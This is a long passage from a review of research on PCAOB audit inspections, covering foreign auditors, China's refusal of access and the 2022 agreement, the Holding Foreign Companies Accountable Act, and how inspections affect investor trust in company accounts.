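Newer research has not filled the gap. Aobdia's inspection data end in 2013, and the PCAOB's *Publications and Working Papers*, a list of research by its staff and fellows, includes no later paper whose title suggests that it repeats his analysis. The agenda of the PCAOB's *2025 Conference on Auditing and Capital Markets* (2025) included papers on partners' pay, private equity in accounting firms and auditors' share ownership, but none whose title suggested a test of how inspection affects the audits of US issuers. The PCAOB has the audit hours and inspection results needed to repeat Aobdia's study for the years since 2013.

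US auditors cannot supply an uninspected control group, because every US firm that audits issuers is subject to PCAOB inspection. To find uninspected auditors of US-listed companies, researchers had to look abroad, where some governments kept the PCAOB's inspectors out.

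## Foreign auditors with and without inspection access

A company based in Toronto or Zurich can list its shares in New York and keep its local auditor. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, that auditor must register with the PCAOB and accept inspection on the same terms as an American firm. Inspections abroad began in 2005, and by the end of 2012 the PCAOB had 911 registered foreign firms, according to *PCAOB International Inspections* (Song, 2014).

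Authorities in China and several European countries refused PCAOB inspections, arguing that giving work papers to a US body would break local law and infringe their sovereignty. In May 2010 the PCAOB published a list of 437 companies from 21 countries whose auditors it could not inspect because of these objections (Song 2012, *PCAOB International Inspection and Audit Quality*). Between 2011 and 2017 it made 16 announcements of agreements with regulators that had previously refused (*The Valuation Impact of PCAOB International Inspections on U.S. Multinational Corporations*), but mainland China continued to refuse until 2022.

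These refusals gave researchers the uninspected group that the United States lacks. For example, a Canadian and a Swiss company listed in New York in 2009 both had to follow US securities law, including the rest of Sarbanes-Oxley, and both had auditors registered with the PCAOB. But only the Canadian auditor had reason to expect an inspection. If the Canadian audits improved and the Swiss ones did not, the other reforms of 2002 cannot easily explain the difference, because they applied to both companies.

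The PCAOB may have access to an auditor it has not yet inspected. At the end of 2012 it had not inspected anyone in 20 of the places where it had registered firms, and in some of them the PCAOB itself had postponed the visit. An auditor in a country that allowed inspections faced only the threat of one until inspectors first came. The 243 foreign inspection reports that Song collected were published an average of about 20 months after the inspection ended. Researchers can therefore estimate separately what happened when an auditor first faced the threat, when inspectors came, and when the report appeared.

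### The threat of inspection

*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) is the main study of the threat of inspection. It compares auditors of SEC-registered foreign companies, some in countries that let the PCAOB inspect and some in countries that did not. In a 2013 conference version, *Blind Spots*, Lamoreaux describes the sample as foreign private issuers, the SEC's category for most foreign companies that list in the United States, and calls access "akin to the threat of inspection". The comparison controls for common economic reasons for a bad audit report, such as financial distress.

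Auditors who could expect an inspector did better on all three of Lamoreaux's proxies:

- They gave more going-concern opinions.
- They reported more material weaknesses in their clients' controls.
- Their clients showed less earnings management, which means using the latitude in accounting rules to make profits look better or smoother than they were.

The first two outcomes are auditor statements that managers dislike and that can lead the client to leave. The third is a property of the client's accounts. Auditors who had just become nervous could have issued more warnings without changing any of the numbers, so the improvement in the accounts makes the whole result more convincing.

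Lamoreaux also looked at the years before PCAOB inspection and found no observable difference between the two sets of auditors. If Canadian auditors had always been stricter than Swiss ones, the gap should have appeared in those years too. The check is stronger for going-concern opinions, which auditors had been giving for decades, than for material weaknesses, because Sarbanes-Oxley introduced the requirement for auditors to give an opinion on ICFR. It also cannot rule out a gap too small to detect with the limited data.

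The positive effect of access appeared both in countries that had their own audit regulator and in countries that had none.

Song's dissertation reached a similar result using the PCAOB's own list. He compared 402 of the 437 listed companies, over 2005 to 2010, with companies whose auditors worked in countries where the PCAOB had carried out inspections by the end of 2009. The listed companies had larger abnormal accruals, and their share prices tracked their accounts less closely. Among companies in financial trouble, those on the list were less likely to receive a going-concern opinion. The comparison begins in 2005, so it cannot establish by itself that the gap was new, but Lamoreaux's check on the earlier years provides some of the missing evidence.

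### The first visit

Krishnan, Krishnan and Song (2017), in *PCAOB International Inspections and Audit Quality*, followed the US-listed clients of foreign auditors through each auditor's first PCAOB inspection. They compared these clients with companies in the same countries that had no US listing or whose auditors the PCAOB had not inspected.

Abnormal accruals fell after the inspection. After the PCAOB published its report, the "value relevance" of the clients' accounts also rose, meaning that profits and assets explained more of the differences in share prices among these companies. This suggests that investors were relying more on the accounts, though it does not prove that the accounts became more accurate.

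Regression to the mean is less of a concern here than in studies of single US engagements, because a bad year at the auditor did not trigger the inspection. The PCAOB had to inspect every foreign auditor eventually, and it scheduled the visits partly by the US market value of each auditor's clients.

Krishnan and colleagues found no systematic difference between auditors whose reports contained deficiencies and auditors whose reports did not. If auditors improved by learning from their mistakes, those with deficiencies should have improved more, because few of the others had much to correct. In Song's collection, 75 of the 104 reports without an audit deficiency had no quality-control criticism either. Auditors may have done most of the improving while they prepared for the visit, or because they now knew that the inspectors would come back, which is closer to deterrence than to learning.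 This result also differs from Aobdia's finding that audit quality in the United States fell on engagements that had just passed inspection.

Song's article reports on 60 foreign auditors that had received at least two inspection reports. Inspectors found audit deficiencies at 52% of them in the first report and 57% in the second, whereas small US firms did better the second time. The increase was about three auditors, and the inspectors reviewed different files each time, so the foreign firms had probably not got worse. But if the first inspection had greatly improved their work, the deficiency rate should have fallen.

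### Clients that the PCAOB does not protect

A foreign auditor with one client listed in New York may have hundreds listed only at home, and the PCAOB has no authority over those clients' audits. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies listed only at home in 55 countries and found that their audits improved after the auditor's first inspection, beyond any effect of the threat of inspection.

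This is evidence of spillover. The SEC does not regulate these companies, so other changes in American securities law did not apply to them and cannot explain why their accounts improved.

Shroff (2015), in *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, draws partly on conversations with auditors and PCAOB staff to explain how inspections could also affect audits of companies not listed in the US. Audit firms usually set firm-wide rules on pay, promotion and which clients to keep. At several firms, for example, a partner's pay did not depend on whether clients later restated their accounts. Inspectors typically recommended that it should, and a firm that agreed would change the incentive for every partner, including those with no US-listed client. Firms also often sent technical bulletins to all their staff after an inspection.

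Stuber and Hogan, by contrast, found that criticism of loan-loss work in the United States did not change audits of private companies. The two results may differ because a firm-wide reform affects more audits than a demand for a larger allowance on one type of account. Foreign firms facing their first outside inspection may also have had more basic problems to fix.

Researchers disagree on how much an inspection adds to the effect of the threat of one. *Audit Regulation and Debt Financing*, which studied borrowing by foreign companies without a US listing, found that the threat mattered more than the inspection for clients of inspected auditors. One study looked at accounts and the other at loans, and lenders could have reacted to the news that an auditor was under oversight well before the first inspection.

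### Borrowing and investment after the report

Shroff asked whether companies could raise more money once investors learned that a regulator had checked their auditor. None of the companies he studied had a US listing, but some used an auditor that the PCAOB inspected because it had at least one US-listed client. The comparison companies used auditors with no such clients. The data covered 35 countries from 2002 to 2014, according to MIT Sloan (2017), where he works.

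The published version of *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (Shroff, 2019) finds that companies responded to an inspection report without deficiencies by raising additional external capital (debt and shares) worth 1.4% of their assets and increasing investment by 0.5% of assets. MIT Sloan's figures imply that the average company in the study raised external capital of about 5% of its assets a year, so the increase would be more than a quarter of the usual amount. The effects were larger for companies that had trouble raising money.

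The estimate grew considerably between the draft and the published version. CAIA's *The Consequences of Auditing the Auditors* (2017) describes a draft in which the companies raised 0.5% of assets on average, or 0.9% when the auditor's report was free of deficiencies. The published figure comparable to that 0.9% is 1.4%. The direction of the estimate stayed the same, so it deserves more confidence than the exact figure.

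The 2015 draft used the delay between an inspection and its published report, which averaged 863 days in Shroff's sample, to separate the effects of better accounts from the effects of greater trust in them. The quality of the companies' accruals improved soon after the inspection, but their borrowing and investment did not change. When the report came out, accrual quality did not improve further, but long-term debt rose from 8.0% to about 8.9% of assets and annual investment from 4.6% to about 5.1%. Shroff concluded that better accounts did not raise borrowing and investment until investors had a reason to believe them. Lenders may instead have needed a couple of years to notice the improvement, but he considered this less likely because earlier research had found that investment responds within about a year.

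The evidence on loan contracts is harder to interpret. A covenant is a condition in a loan, such as a limit on debt relative to profit. Lenders who trust the accounts can write more covenants, but they may also accept fewer and looser ones because they need less protection, so covenants are a poor test of trust. Shroff found signs that inspections increased the use of financial covenants, while *Audit Regulation and Debt Financing* found fewer and looser covenants where the PCAOB had access.

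### Whether access caused the difference

#### Governments did not grant access at random

Governments that refused PCAOB inspections did so for legal and diplomatic reasons, and probably not because of the quality of audits at a few dozen companies listed in New York. This makes it useful to compare auditors in countries that refused inspections with auditors in countries that allowed them. However, a government that let the PCAOB inspect may have been tightening its own audit rules in the same years, and audits would then have improved for both reasons.

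New local inspectors cannot have caused the improvement Lamoreaux found in countries without a local regulator. The 16 later agreements also help, because each country that changed from closed to open gave researchers a new before-and-after comparison. *Costs of Public Auditor Oversight* (Lamoreaux, Myers and Snow, 2024) uses this staggered timing. A rival explanation has to account for changes in many countries in different years, which is harder than explaining one gap between two fixed groups.

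#### Blocking countries differ from the others

The blocked group combined China with rich European countries, and the open group ranged from Canada to India. Companies in the two groups went through different booms, crises and changes in local law after 2005. Although there was no gap between the groups before the inspections, they might still have diverged without them. In Song's data, the benefits of inspection were also concentrated in common-law countries and among Big Four clients, so the average combines very different results from different places.

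Comparing companies inside the same country largely removes this problem, because they share an economy and a legal system. Krishnan and colleagues did this, as did Shroff, who paired each company with a similar one in the same country and industry and checked that the two groups' debt and investment had moved in parallel before the inspection. Strict matching left only 13,740 of his 89,225 yearly observations for the tests of what happened after an inspection, so the result describes companies that have a close match.

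Within-country comparisons can also mislead, because an auditor that wins clients listed in New York is likely to be larger or more ambitious than its neighbours and might have improved faster anyway. The staggered timing of inspections reduces this problem, since Shroff could also compare companies whose auditors the PCAOB had inspected with companies whose auditors it had not yet inspected. Spillover of the kind that Fung and colleagues found could instead make the effect of inspection look smaller, if some of the companies that Krishnan and colleagues used for comparison had inspected auditors.

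#### Companies choose their listing and their auditor

A company with something to hide has a reason to avoid a US listing if inspectors might read its auditor's files, and less reason if its home country blocks inspections. Suppose 100 companies from a country that allows inspections are listed in the United States, and ten have poor accounts. If five of those ten leave when inspections begin, the share with poor accounts falls from 10% to about 5% (5 of 95), even though no auditor has changed how it works.

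Studies of companies without a US listing avoid this problem because those companies could not leave the American market to escape inspectors. Their choice of auditor still matters, particularly because inspected foreign auditors gained 4% to 6% in market share (Aobdia and Shroff, 2020, *Regulatory oversight and auditor market share*). If better-run companies moved to inspected auditors, those auditors' clients would look better on average. Shroff therefore kept only companies that had the same auditor before and after inspection.

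#### More warnings may mean more caution

Lamoreaux treats additional going-concern opinions as a sign of better auditing. But an auditor worried about inspection could also protect itself by issuing these opinions to more clients, whether or not they are likely to fail. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 clients in financial trouble, 100 of which will fail within a year.

| | Warnings | Failing clients warned about | Failing clients missed | False alarms |
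|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection access | 60 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Access, and auditors judge better | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Access, and auditors add warnings at random | 100 | 33 | 67 | 67 |

A researcher who counts opinions sees the same increase in both of the last two rows, from 60 to 100. In the third row, investors gain almost nothing, because 37 of the 40 additional companies that receive a warning do not deserve one. The warnings may also make it harder for the 40 companies to borrow.

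American research gives this objection some support. *There's No Place Like Home* found that smaller auditors in states where going-concern opinions had recently been common were up to 6% more likely to issue new ones. They raised more false alarms but missed just as many failures. Using confidential PCAOB data, Aobdia found in *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality* that audits ending in a going-concern opinion were more likely to have a Part I finding. He suggests a "disclaimer effect", in which an auditor who has attached a warning may feel protected and do less work on the rest of the audit.

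Lamoreaux's other results are the best evidence that inspection access did more than increase the number of warnings. They include lower earnings management, which auditors cannot achieve by adding a paragraph to their own report. Krishnan and colleagues and Fung and colleagues also found improvements using measures other than the number of warnings. In the United States, DeFond and Lennox found no significant loss of accuracy when adverse opinions on internal control over financial reporting became more common. For going-concern opinions abroad, the most direct evidence would be how many of the warned companies failed. Until that is known, the extra warnings are the weakest evidence of better audits among Lamoreaux's three outcomes.

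Lower accruals are similarly hard to interpret. Managers who can no longer inflate profits through accounting estimates may do so through business decisions, such as cutting research to reach a profit target, which is called real earnings management. The 2024 study by Lamoreaux and colleagues identifies this, along with lost innovation, as a drawback of auditor oversight. Some of the apparent improvement in the accounts might therefore come with worse business decisions that the usual proxies don't measure.

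Together, the foreign studies are stronger evidence that inspection improves audits than the American studies are. Each study has a different gap, so a single alternative explanation is unlikely to explain all the results. The evidence is strongest on accruals and investors' trust, and weaker on whether the additional warnings were right.

### Countries that already have an inspector

Lamoreaux found that PCAOB inspection access helped in countries with a local audit regulator. This is weak evidence that a second inspector adds anything where the local regulator is competent, because a regulator may exist without inspecting anyone.

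Shroff's split is more useful because it separates countries by whether the local regulator inspects auditors. The gains in financing and investment were larger in countries with no regulator or with one that did not inspect. His 1.4% average therefore overstates the gain to expect where the local regulator does inspect. If half of the companies were in countries without local inspections and gained 2.0% (an invented figure), the other half would have to gain only 0.8% for the average to be 1.4%.

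By the end of 2012, the PCAOB had inspected jointly with the local regulator in eight countries, including Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. Under its Rule 4012, it relies more on a foreign regulator that is independent of the auditing profession, has its own funding and has a good record. Krishnan and colleagues found that abnormal accruals fell after both joint and PCAOB-only inspections, and fell more after joint ones. Value relevance, however, rose more where the PCAOB had inspected alone.

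These results are consistent with Shroff's if investors' trust in accounts can differ from the accounts' accuracy. Where a respected local regulator already inspected auditors, investors probably trusted the accounts, and the PCAOB could add little to that trust. The accounts could still become more accurate, perhaps because the local inspectors knew the language, the law and the firms. The local regulator may also have produced most of the improvement in joint inspections, since the two regulators inspected at the same time and the data cannot separate their effects. Auditors in joint countries may also have been better able to act on criticism.

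The PCAOB can also bar an auditor from working for any company listed in the United States, which a local regulator cannot do. This threat may matter most to firms whose most valuable clients are listed there. Shroff notes that the PCAOB also fined PwC's Indian firm $1.5 million over the audit of Satyam, an Indian technology company listed in both countries.

Very few studies measure what local inspectors achieve on their own. *Insights into auditor public oversight boards*, a survey of inspectors, reports that the vast majority of inspection studies concern the PCAOB. A government can reasonably expect a second inspector to have a smaller effect than average, mainly because the country's investors already have some reason to trust the accounts, but the evidence does not show how much smaller.

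In his 2015 draft, Shroff wrote that the effects of inspecting foreign auditors on their clients' debt and investment were unlikely to carry over to American companies. His sample came from countries with weaker regulation, and its companies started with less debt and investment than American companies of similar size, so a given increase was larger in percentage terms.

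## China's refusal of access and the 2022 agreement

China agreed to allow PCAOB inspections in 2022, after Congress passed a law that would otherwise have stopped the shares of about 200 Chinese companies from trading in the United States.

American investors already had reason to worry about these companies. In the early 2000s, about 150 Chinese businesses entered US markets through reverse mergers, in which a company takes over a dormant listed shell and gains its listing without paying for a share offering. *Will PCAOB's Access to Auditors of Chinese-Based Firms Reduce the Risk* (Crumbley, Grossman and Grossman, 2025) reports that 17% of them later faced fraud allegations from the SEC or shareholders.

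### Beijing's grounds and Washington's reply

An audit firm in mainland China or Hong Kong needed government permission to release papers that the authorities considered sensitive, and staff who released them without permission risked prison. Chinese securities law also bars foreign regulators from collecting evidence directly in China. The Chinese government defended these rules on grounds of sovereignty, state secrecy and national security.

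The secrecy argument has some substance, because work papers contain much more than published accounts. Those for a state oil company may include contract terms and data on its reserves. But Beijing's refusal also covered companies with no obvious secrets, such as the coffee chain Luckin.

As a compromise, Chinese officials offered to let the PCAOB pick any state-owned enterprise for a trial joint inspection, according to Compliance Week. William Duhnke, then the PCAOB's chairman, called the Chinese proposals "materially deficient" because Beijing had not accepted the board's core principles of access. The dispute was over who would choose the audits and whether inspectors would see the whole file. Joint inspection itself was probably not the obstacle, since the PCAOB already inspected jointly with several other regulators.

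US officials mainly argued for equal treatment. Auditors in more than 50 other jurisdictions accepted inspection on the PCAOB's terms, and an exception for China would have given Chinese companies access to American investors under weaker supervision than their competitors faced.

### Pressure on the auditors

US and Chinese regulators discussed audit oversight in Beijing in July 2011 (SEC's *U.S. and Chinese Regulators Meet in Beijing on Audit Oversight Cooperation* (2011)), but the talks did not lead to inspections. In December 2012 the SEC opened a case against the Chinese affiliates of the Big Four and BDO because they had refused, citing Chinese law, to hand over work papers it had demanded on Chinese clients it suspected of fraud.

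In May 2013 the PCAOB signed a memorandum with the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) and the Chinese finance ministry. It let the PCAOB request work papers for an investigation, but it did not let inspectors choose audits and review them. Investigators need a reason to suspect an audit before they request its work papers, and outsiders rarely have a way to tell that an audit was careless. In 2021 the PCAOB also complained that Chinese authorities "persistently" took positions that kept agreements from being completed or carried out (Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* (2021)).

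An SEC administrative judge ruled in January 2014 that the Chinese affiliates of the Big Four should be suspended from auditing US-listed companies for six months. The firms appealed, and the suspension never took effect. In February 2015 each of them settled for $500,000 and agreed to follow procedures for future document requests.

### The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act

In 2020 Luckin Coffee, which was listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that employees had fabricated sales. Its shares fell by about 80%, and it paid a $180 million penalty to the SEC. Luckin was a poor example of what inspection could have prevented, because the fraud came out before its auditor had signed an opinion on the accounts for the year of the fraud. But the scandal increased support in Congress for acting against Beijing's refusal to allow inspections. The Senate passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable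 Act in May 2020, and the House passed it in December.

The Act works in four steps:

1. The PCAOB determines whether a foreign authority's position prevents it from inspecting or investigating audit firms "completely". A determination stands until the board changes it, and the board must reassess it every year (Winston & Strawn's *SEC Approves PCAOB Framework for Determinations Under Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*).
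2. The SEC identifies each issuer whose audit report came from a firm covered by the determination. These issuers must also disclose the influence their government has over them.
3. Each year in which the SEC identifies an issuer counts as a "non-inspection year" for that issuer.
4. After three consecutive non-inspection years, the SEC must ban trading in the issuer's securities on US exchanges and over the counter.

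A company can escape by hiring an auditor that the PCAOB is able to inspect.

The PCAOB's first determinations, in December 2021, covered 35 audit firms in mainland China and 28 in Hong Kong. The SEC then identified more than 170 issuers that used them (Linklaters' *China provides complete access to PCAOB to inspect audit firms*). In December 2022 Congress cut the number of consecutive years without inspection that triggers a trading ban from three to two. The table compares what would have happened to one of these issuers under each rule with what did happen.

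| Accounts for | Refusal continues, three-year rule | Refusal continues, two-year rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Year 1 | Year 1 | Year 1 |
| 2022 | Year 2 | Year 2, trading ban in 2023 | PCAOB finds full access, count returns to zero |
| 2023 | Year 3, trading ban in 2024 | Ban already in force | Zero |

### Why the threat to clients worked

The SEC's case had penalised firms that could not comply. A partner in Shanghai who handed over the papers risked prison in China, so no American fine was likely to change the firm's behaviour. Only Beijing could lift the restriction, and the case did Beijing little harm, since the four settlements totalled $2 million. Suspending the firms would have done more harm, but it would also have left many companies without an auditor, including American groups with Chinese subsidiaries, which gave the SEC a reason not to insist.

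The Act put the cost on the companies. The SEC estimated that about 200 issuers worth between $1 trillion and $2 trillion faced a ban (SEC's *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations*). If the threat lowered the value of $1 trillion of shares by 1%, the owners would lose $10 billion, 5,000 times the settlements. Some of those owners were Chinese founders and state bodies with influence in Beijing. The ban was also automatic, so Chinese officials could not hope that the SEC would back down as the date approached.

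Erica Williams, the PCAOB's chair at the time, said access was possible only because of this leverage (PCAOB (2022)). The CSRC said it had always wanted to resolve the matter through cooperation (Xinhua (2022)). Williams had an interest in crediting Congress, but the timing supports her account. After more than a decade of refusal, the CSRC began helping with PCAOB document requests in April 2022, four months after the first determinations, and signed an agreement in August.

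Beijing may also have limited how much information the agreement would expose. On August 12, 2022, two weeks before the signing, five state-owned companies announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited low turnover and high costs, but Crumbley and colleagues suggest that the finance ministry may have wanted to keep sensitive information from US regulators.

The ban would also have hurt American shareholders, who would have had to sell at depressed prices or move their holdings to another exchange.

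### The August protocol and the autumn test

The agreement of August 26, 2022 consists of a Statement of Protocol and two further agreements, on inspections and on investigations (SEC's *Statement of Protocol*). The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the signing sets out three terms:

- The PCAOB alone chooses the firms, audits and possible violations it examines, without consulting Chinese authorities.
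- Its staff can see complete work papers and keep the information they need.
- Its staff can interview and take testimony from anyone involved in the audits.

Earlier arrangements with China had disappointed the PCAOB, so Williams warned that the test would be whether the 2022 agreement led to access. More than 30 PCAOB staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong between September and November. The team was more than twice the usual size and stayed about three weeks longer than usual. According to the South China Morning Post's *US regulators complete inspection of US-listed Chinese firms' audit records*, China had never before let audit records leave the mainland for inspection.

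The inspectors chose KPMG Huazhen, KPMG's mainland firm, and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong. According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), they deliberately picked from the kinds of audit that Beijing had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned enterprises. They began with five audits and later added three. Two of the additions were audits in which the firm had done part of the work for another auditor. They added the third after one of the firms disclosed new information on the first day.

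The PCAOB reported that it received every document it asked for, without redactions, and every interview. On December 15 it withdrew the 2021 determinations.

The 2022 inspections were a demanding test of whether Beijing would open the files it most wanted to protect. They were weaker evidence that access would last, because inspectors visited two of the 63 firms in a year when Chinese officials knew that a single refusal could keep the count toward a trading ban running. Williams said that the finding was not "a clean bill of health" for the firms and that the board could reverse it at any time.

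### The first inspection reports

The PCAOB published the reports in May 2023. Inspectors had found deficiencies in all four audits they reviewed at KPMG Huazhen and in three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. Williams called these deficiency rates "unacceptable". Most of the audits were of 2021 accounts, so the firms would have finished them before the August agreement, when they had little reason to expect an inspection.

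The deficiencies included inadequate testing of revenue, inventory, goodwill and cash. The failures in testing cash are the most troubling, since an auditor can usually check a bank balance by writing to the bank. Both firms accepted the findings and promised changes.

The Big Four's deficiency rate in the United States that year was 26%. If each of the eight Chinese audits had had the same 26% chance of being deficient, the probability of finding seven or more deficient would have been about 1 in 2,000. Chance therefore doesn't explain the gap, but the choice of audits may explain part of it, because the inspectors picked files that Beijing had wanted to keep closed. The sample is also so small that it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100% among audits of this kind.

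The PCAOB said the findings were consistent in type and number with its first inspections in other countries, but it gave no figures. Song's data allow a rough comparison. About half of his foreign auditors had at least one deficient audit in their first report, so it is unremarkable that both Chinese firms did. But many of Song's auditors were small, and his figure counts firms rather than audits, so we can't tell from it whether seven deficient audits out of eight was normal.

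Later inspections should show whether the firms improved, though small samples will make improvement hard to detect. If four of eight audits in a second round were deficient, a drop at least that large would occur by chance about one time in seven even if the firms had not improved.

### The sanctions that followed

In November 2023 the PCAOB fined three Chinese firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million. PwC Hong Kong paid $4 million and PwC's mainland firm $3 million for failing to detect or prevent cheating on internal training tests about US auditing. More than a thousand people at the Hong Kong firm and hundreds at the mainland firm had used two unauthorised apps to share answers.

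The case against the third firm, Shandong Haoxin, concerned its audit work. In early 2019 Haoxin told Gridsum, a Chinese data-analysis company whose auditor had just been dismissed, that it would approve three years of accounts. It then signed the opinion after doing little work of its own, relying mainly on the previous auditor's draft work papers. The PCAOB fined Haoxin $750,000, barred it from taking new clients and required it to hire an independent monitor. Readers of the opinion could not have known how little work Haoxin had done, so cases like this are the best argument for access to audit files.

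In July 2025 the PCAOB revoked the registration of a Hong Kong firm, Centurion ZD, and fined the firm and its only partner $75,000 over audit work for Luckin and two other companies (Bloomberg Tax, *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day*, 2025).

Beijing had objected to foreign oversight of auditors in China, but it was willing to punish them itself. In 2024 the CSRC sanctioned PwC's mainland firm over its audits of Evergrande, a huge property developer.

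### Share prices, listings and auditors

Researchers have mostly studied the Act through event studies of share prices, which compare a share's return around an announcement with the return expected given how the rest of the market moved. For example, if a share was expected to rise 1% on the day but fell 3%, its abnormal return is −4%.

Crumbley and colleagues summarise three such studies of prices. Donley, Legoria, Reichelt and Walton found that, from 2018 to 2020, Chinese shares fell after regulators' statements about the lack of inspections and after legislative steps. Shares of small companies listed only in the United States fell most, while shares of companies also listed elsewhere did not fall.

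This pattern suggests that investors mainly feared losing the American market. If the news had made them doubt the accounts, shares in companies with a second listing should have fallen too, because many of these companies used the same uninspected auditors. However, these companies may also have been larger and better known, and investors may already have trusted their accounts more.

Hoitash, Hoitash and Krause found that after the Act passed, companies with a second listing or an auditor that the PCAOB already inspected lost less value, while companies short of money lost more. During the negotiations, shares fell after pessimistic statements by US regulators and rose after hopeful press reports that cited unnamed insiders, but did not react to statements by Chinese regulators.

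Wei and Ghosh found that Chinese companies did better than other Asian ones before the bill was introduced, and worse from then until the August 2022 agreement. The Act is only one possible cause, because Beijing's 2021 crackdown on its own technology companies came in the same period. The size of the effect is also unclear. Crumbley and colleagues quote losses from the study of 46% on Chinese shares and 61% on other Asian shares, which would mean that the Chinese shares did better.

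None of these results measures whether audits improved. Lamoreaux's comparison of many countries gives some reason to expect that they did, since auditors did better work once they could expect to be inspected. A direct test could compare the US-listed and Hong Kong-listed clients of the same Chinese audit firms before and after 2022. It would understate the effect if the firms changed their methods for every client, as Fung and colleagues found in other countries.

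Some companies changed auditors instead of waiting to see whether an agreement would hold. Of 174 Chinese companies whose auditors needed inspecting, 24 switched between 2022 and May 2023, and 15 of those moved from a Chinese or Hong Kong auditor to one in the United States or Singapore. But changing auditors doesn't necessarily change who does the work. In December 2025 the PCAOB sanctioned a US firm partly for failing to supervise an unregistered firm in China.

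The Chinese companies still listed on the three largest US exchanges were worth $848 billion in January 2024, down from $1.03 trillion a year earlier. The PCAOB had already secured access, so the fall was probably due more to the Chinese economy than to the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act.

### Renewed scrutiny in 2026

In February 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, told the Senate Banking Committee that Chinese auditors would be "one of the main issues" for the PCAOB's new board. He wanted the board to evaluate whether there was "robust access by competent auditors operating under our rules" (Bloomberg Tax, *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins*, 2026). *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) describes the concern as a suspicion that China may be gaming the agreement.

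Beijing could keep sensitive audits from inspectors without refusing any request. It could let them read every file they chose while sensitive companies left the US market, as the five state-owned ones did, or switched to small foreign auditors who sign work done in China. The PCAOB's three tests of access would not detect either change. To catch both, the PCAOB would have to check who performed each audit, as it did in the December 2025 case, and track which companies had left.

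PCAOB Chairman Logothetis finished a visit to Hong Kong on October 9, 2026, and then spent four days on the mainland, where he observed inspections in Shanghai. On October 14 he met the CSRC's chairman, Wu Qing, and a vice-minister of finance, Guo Tingting, in Beijing (China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026)). This was the first trip to mainland China by a head of the PCAOB. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that the American side repeated that it would not lower its inspection standards in China and that continued full access was the key to cooperation.

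The inspectors' presence in Shanghai is a change from 2022, when they worked in Hong Kong. It is a good sign for access, but both governments have every reason to make an inspection run smoothly when the chairman attends. If the board found at the end of 2026 that China was obstructing its work, the two-year count would lead to a trading ban in 2028.

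## Whether investors and audit clients use inspection results

Shares in Chinese companies rose and fell with news about whether American inspectors would gain access to audit files, before any inspections had begun. Investors can value inspection in this way without learning anything about a particular auditor. In an invented example, investors think 10% of the companies audited by each of two firms have wrong accounts, and they lower that estimate to 6% for both firms when inspections begin. They now trust all the accounts more, but they still have no reason to prefer one auditor to the other. If they then read the inspection reports and change their estimates to 4% for one firm and 8% for the other, they have also learned something about the individual firms.

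In the United States, there is fairly good evidence that inspection raised investors' general trust in company accounts. The evidence that clients use inspection reports to tell one audit firm from another is weaker and contradictory.

### Share prices and earnings news

*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, by Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, is the main study of investors' general trust in financial reporting. It measures how strongly share prices respond when a company's profit differs from what investors expected.

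Investors who hear a surprising profit figure move their own estimate only part of the way towards it, because the figure may be wrong. If they expected $2.00 a share, the company reports $2.50, and they give the new figure half the weight, their estimate rises to $2.25. In a simple model the weight is V/(V + N), where V is the variance of genuine surprises and N is the variance of the errors in reported profit. If V and N are equal, the weight is one half. If better auditing then cuts N by a third, the weight rises to 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6 and the estimate to $2.30. Investors who trust the figures more also react more to bad news, so a rise in share prices does not by itself raise the measure.

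In a December 2018 draft, Leuz and his co-authors measure the earnings surprise as the difference between a company's annual earnings per share and the median analyst forecast. They measure the response as the share's return over the three days around the earnings announcement, minus the market's return. They use a difference-in-differences design, with separate comparison groups for large and small auditors.

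| Clients of | Compared with | Price change for a 1% surprise, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large US auditors | Foreign companies listed in the US whose auditors the PCAOB had not yet inspected | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| Small US auditors | Clients of small auditors still waiting for their first inspection | 3.7% (assumed) | 4.7% |

For a $50 share, an earnings surprise of 1% of the price is 50 cents of profit per share. That surprise would have moved the price by about $1.85 before inspections and by about $2.20 under them. The response grew by roughly a fifth at the large auditors' clients and by more than a quarter at the small auditors' clients. The researchers consider the increase at the large auditors' clients about as large as the drop in response that follows a major blow to credibility, such as an accounting scandal.

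The effect was not significant at the end of the limited inspections of 2003, weak after the PCAOB published its reports on them, and clear after the full inspections of 2004. It came almost entirely from profitable companies. This makes sense because investors do not expect losses to last, so they hardly react to their size.

The first reports may have mattered because investors learned from them about the inspector rather than the auditors. All four of the largest firms received quality-control criticisms in 2003, so investors could not use that fact to rank them, but they could see that the new board was willing to criticise them. In a 2016 draft, Leuz and his co-authors argue that a bad finding probably lowers trust in the firm concerned, while the inspection system can raise trust in American accounts as a whole.

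They also tested trading volume around the 10-K, the annual report that a US company files with the SEC. They compared each company's volume from one day before the filing to three days after with its usual volume. Unusual trading around the filing rose by 14.6% relative to the comparison group after inspections began. This measure needs no analyst forecasts, but researchers can't measure how surprising a whole annual report is, so trading might have risen because the reports contained more news. The result held when the researchers controlled for the length of the filing, which is only a crude measure of its content.

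### Separating inspection from the rest of Sarbanes-Oxley

Several other reforms from the same years were also meant to make accounts more credible. Chief executives had to certify their companies' accounts from August 2002, and new rules on the independence of audit committees took effect in April 2003. Both applied to the foreign companies in the comparison group at the same time, so difference-in-differences should remove their effect.

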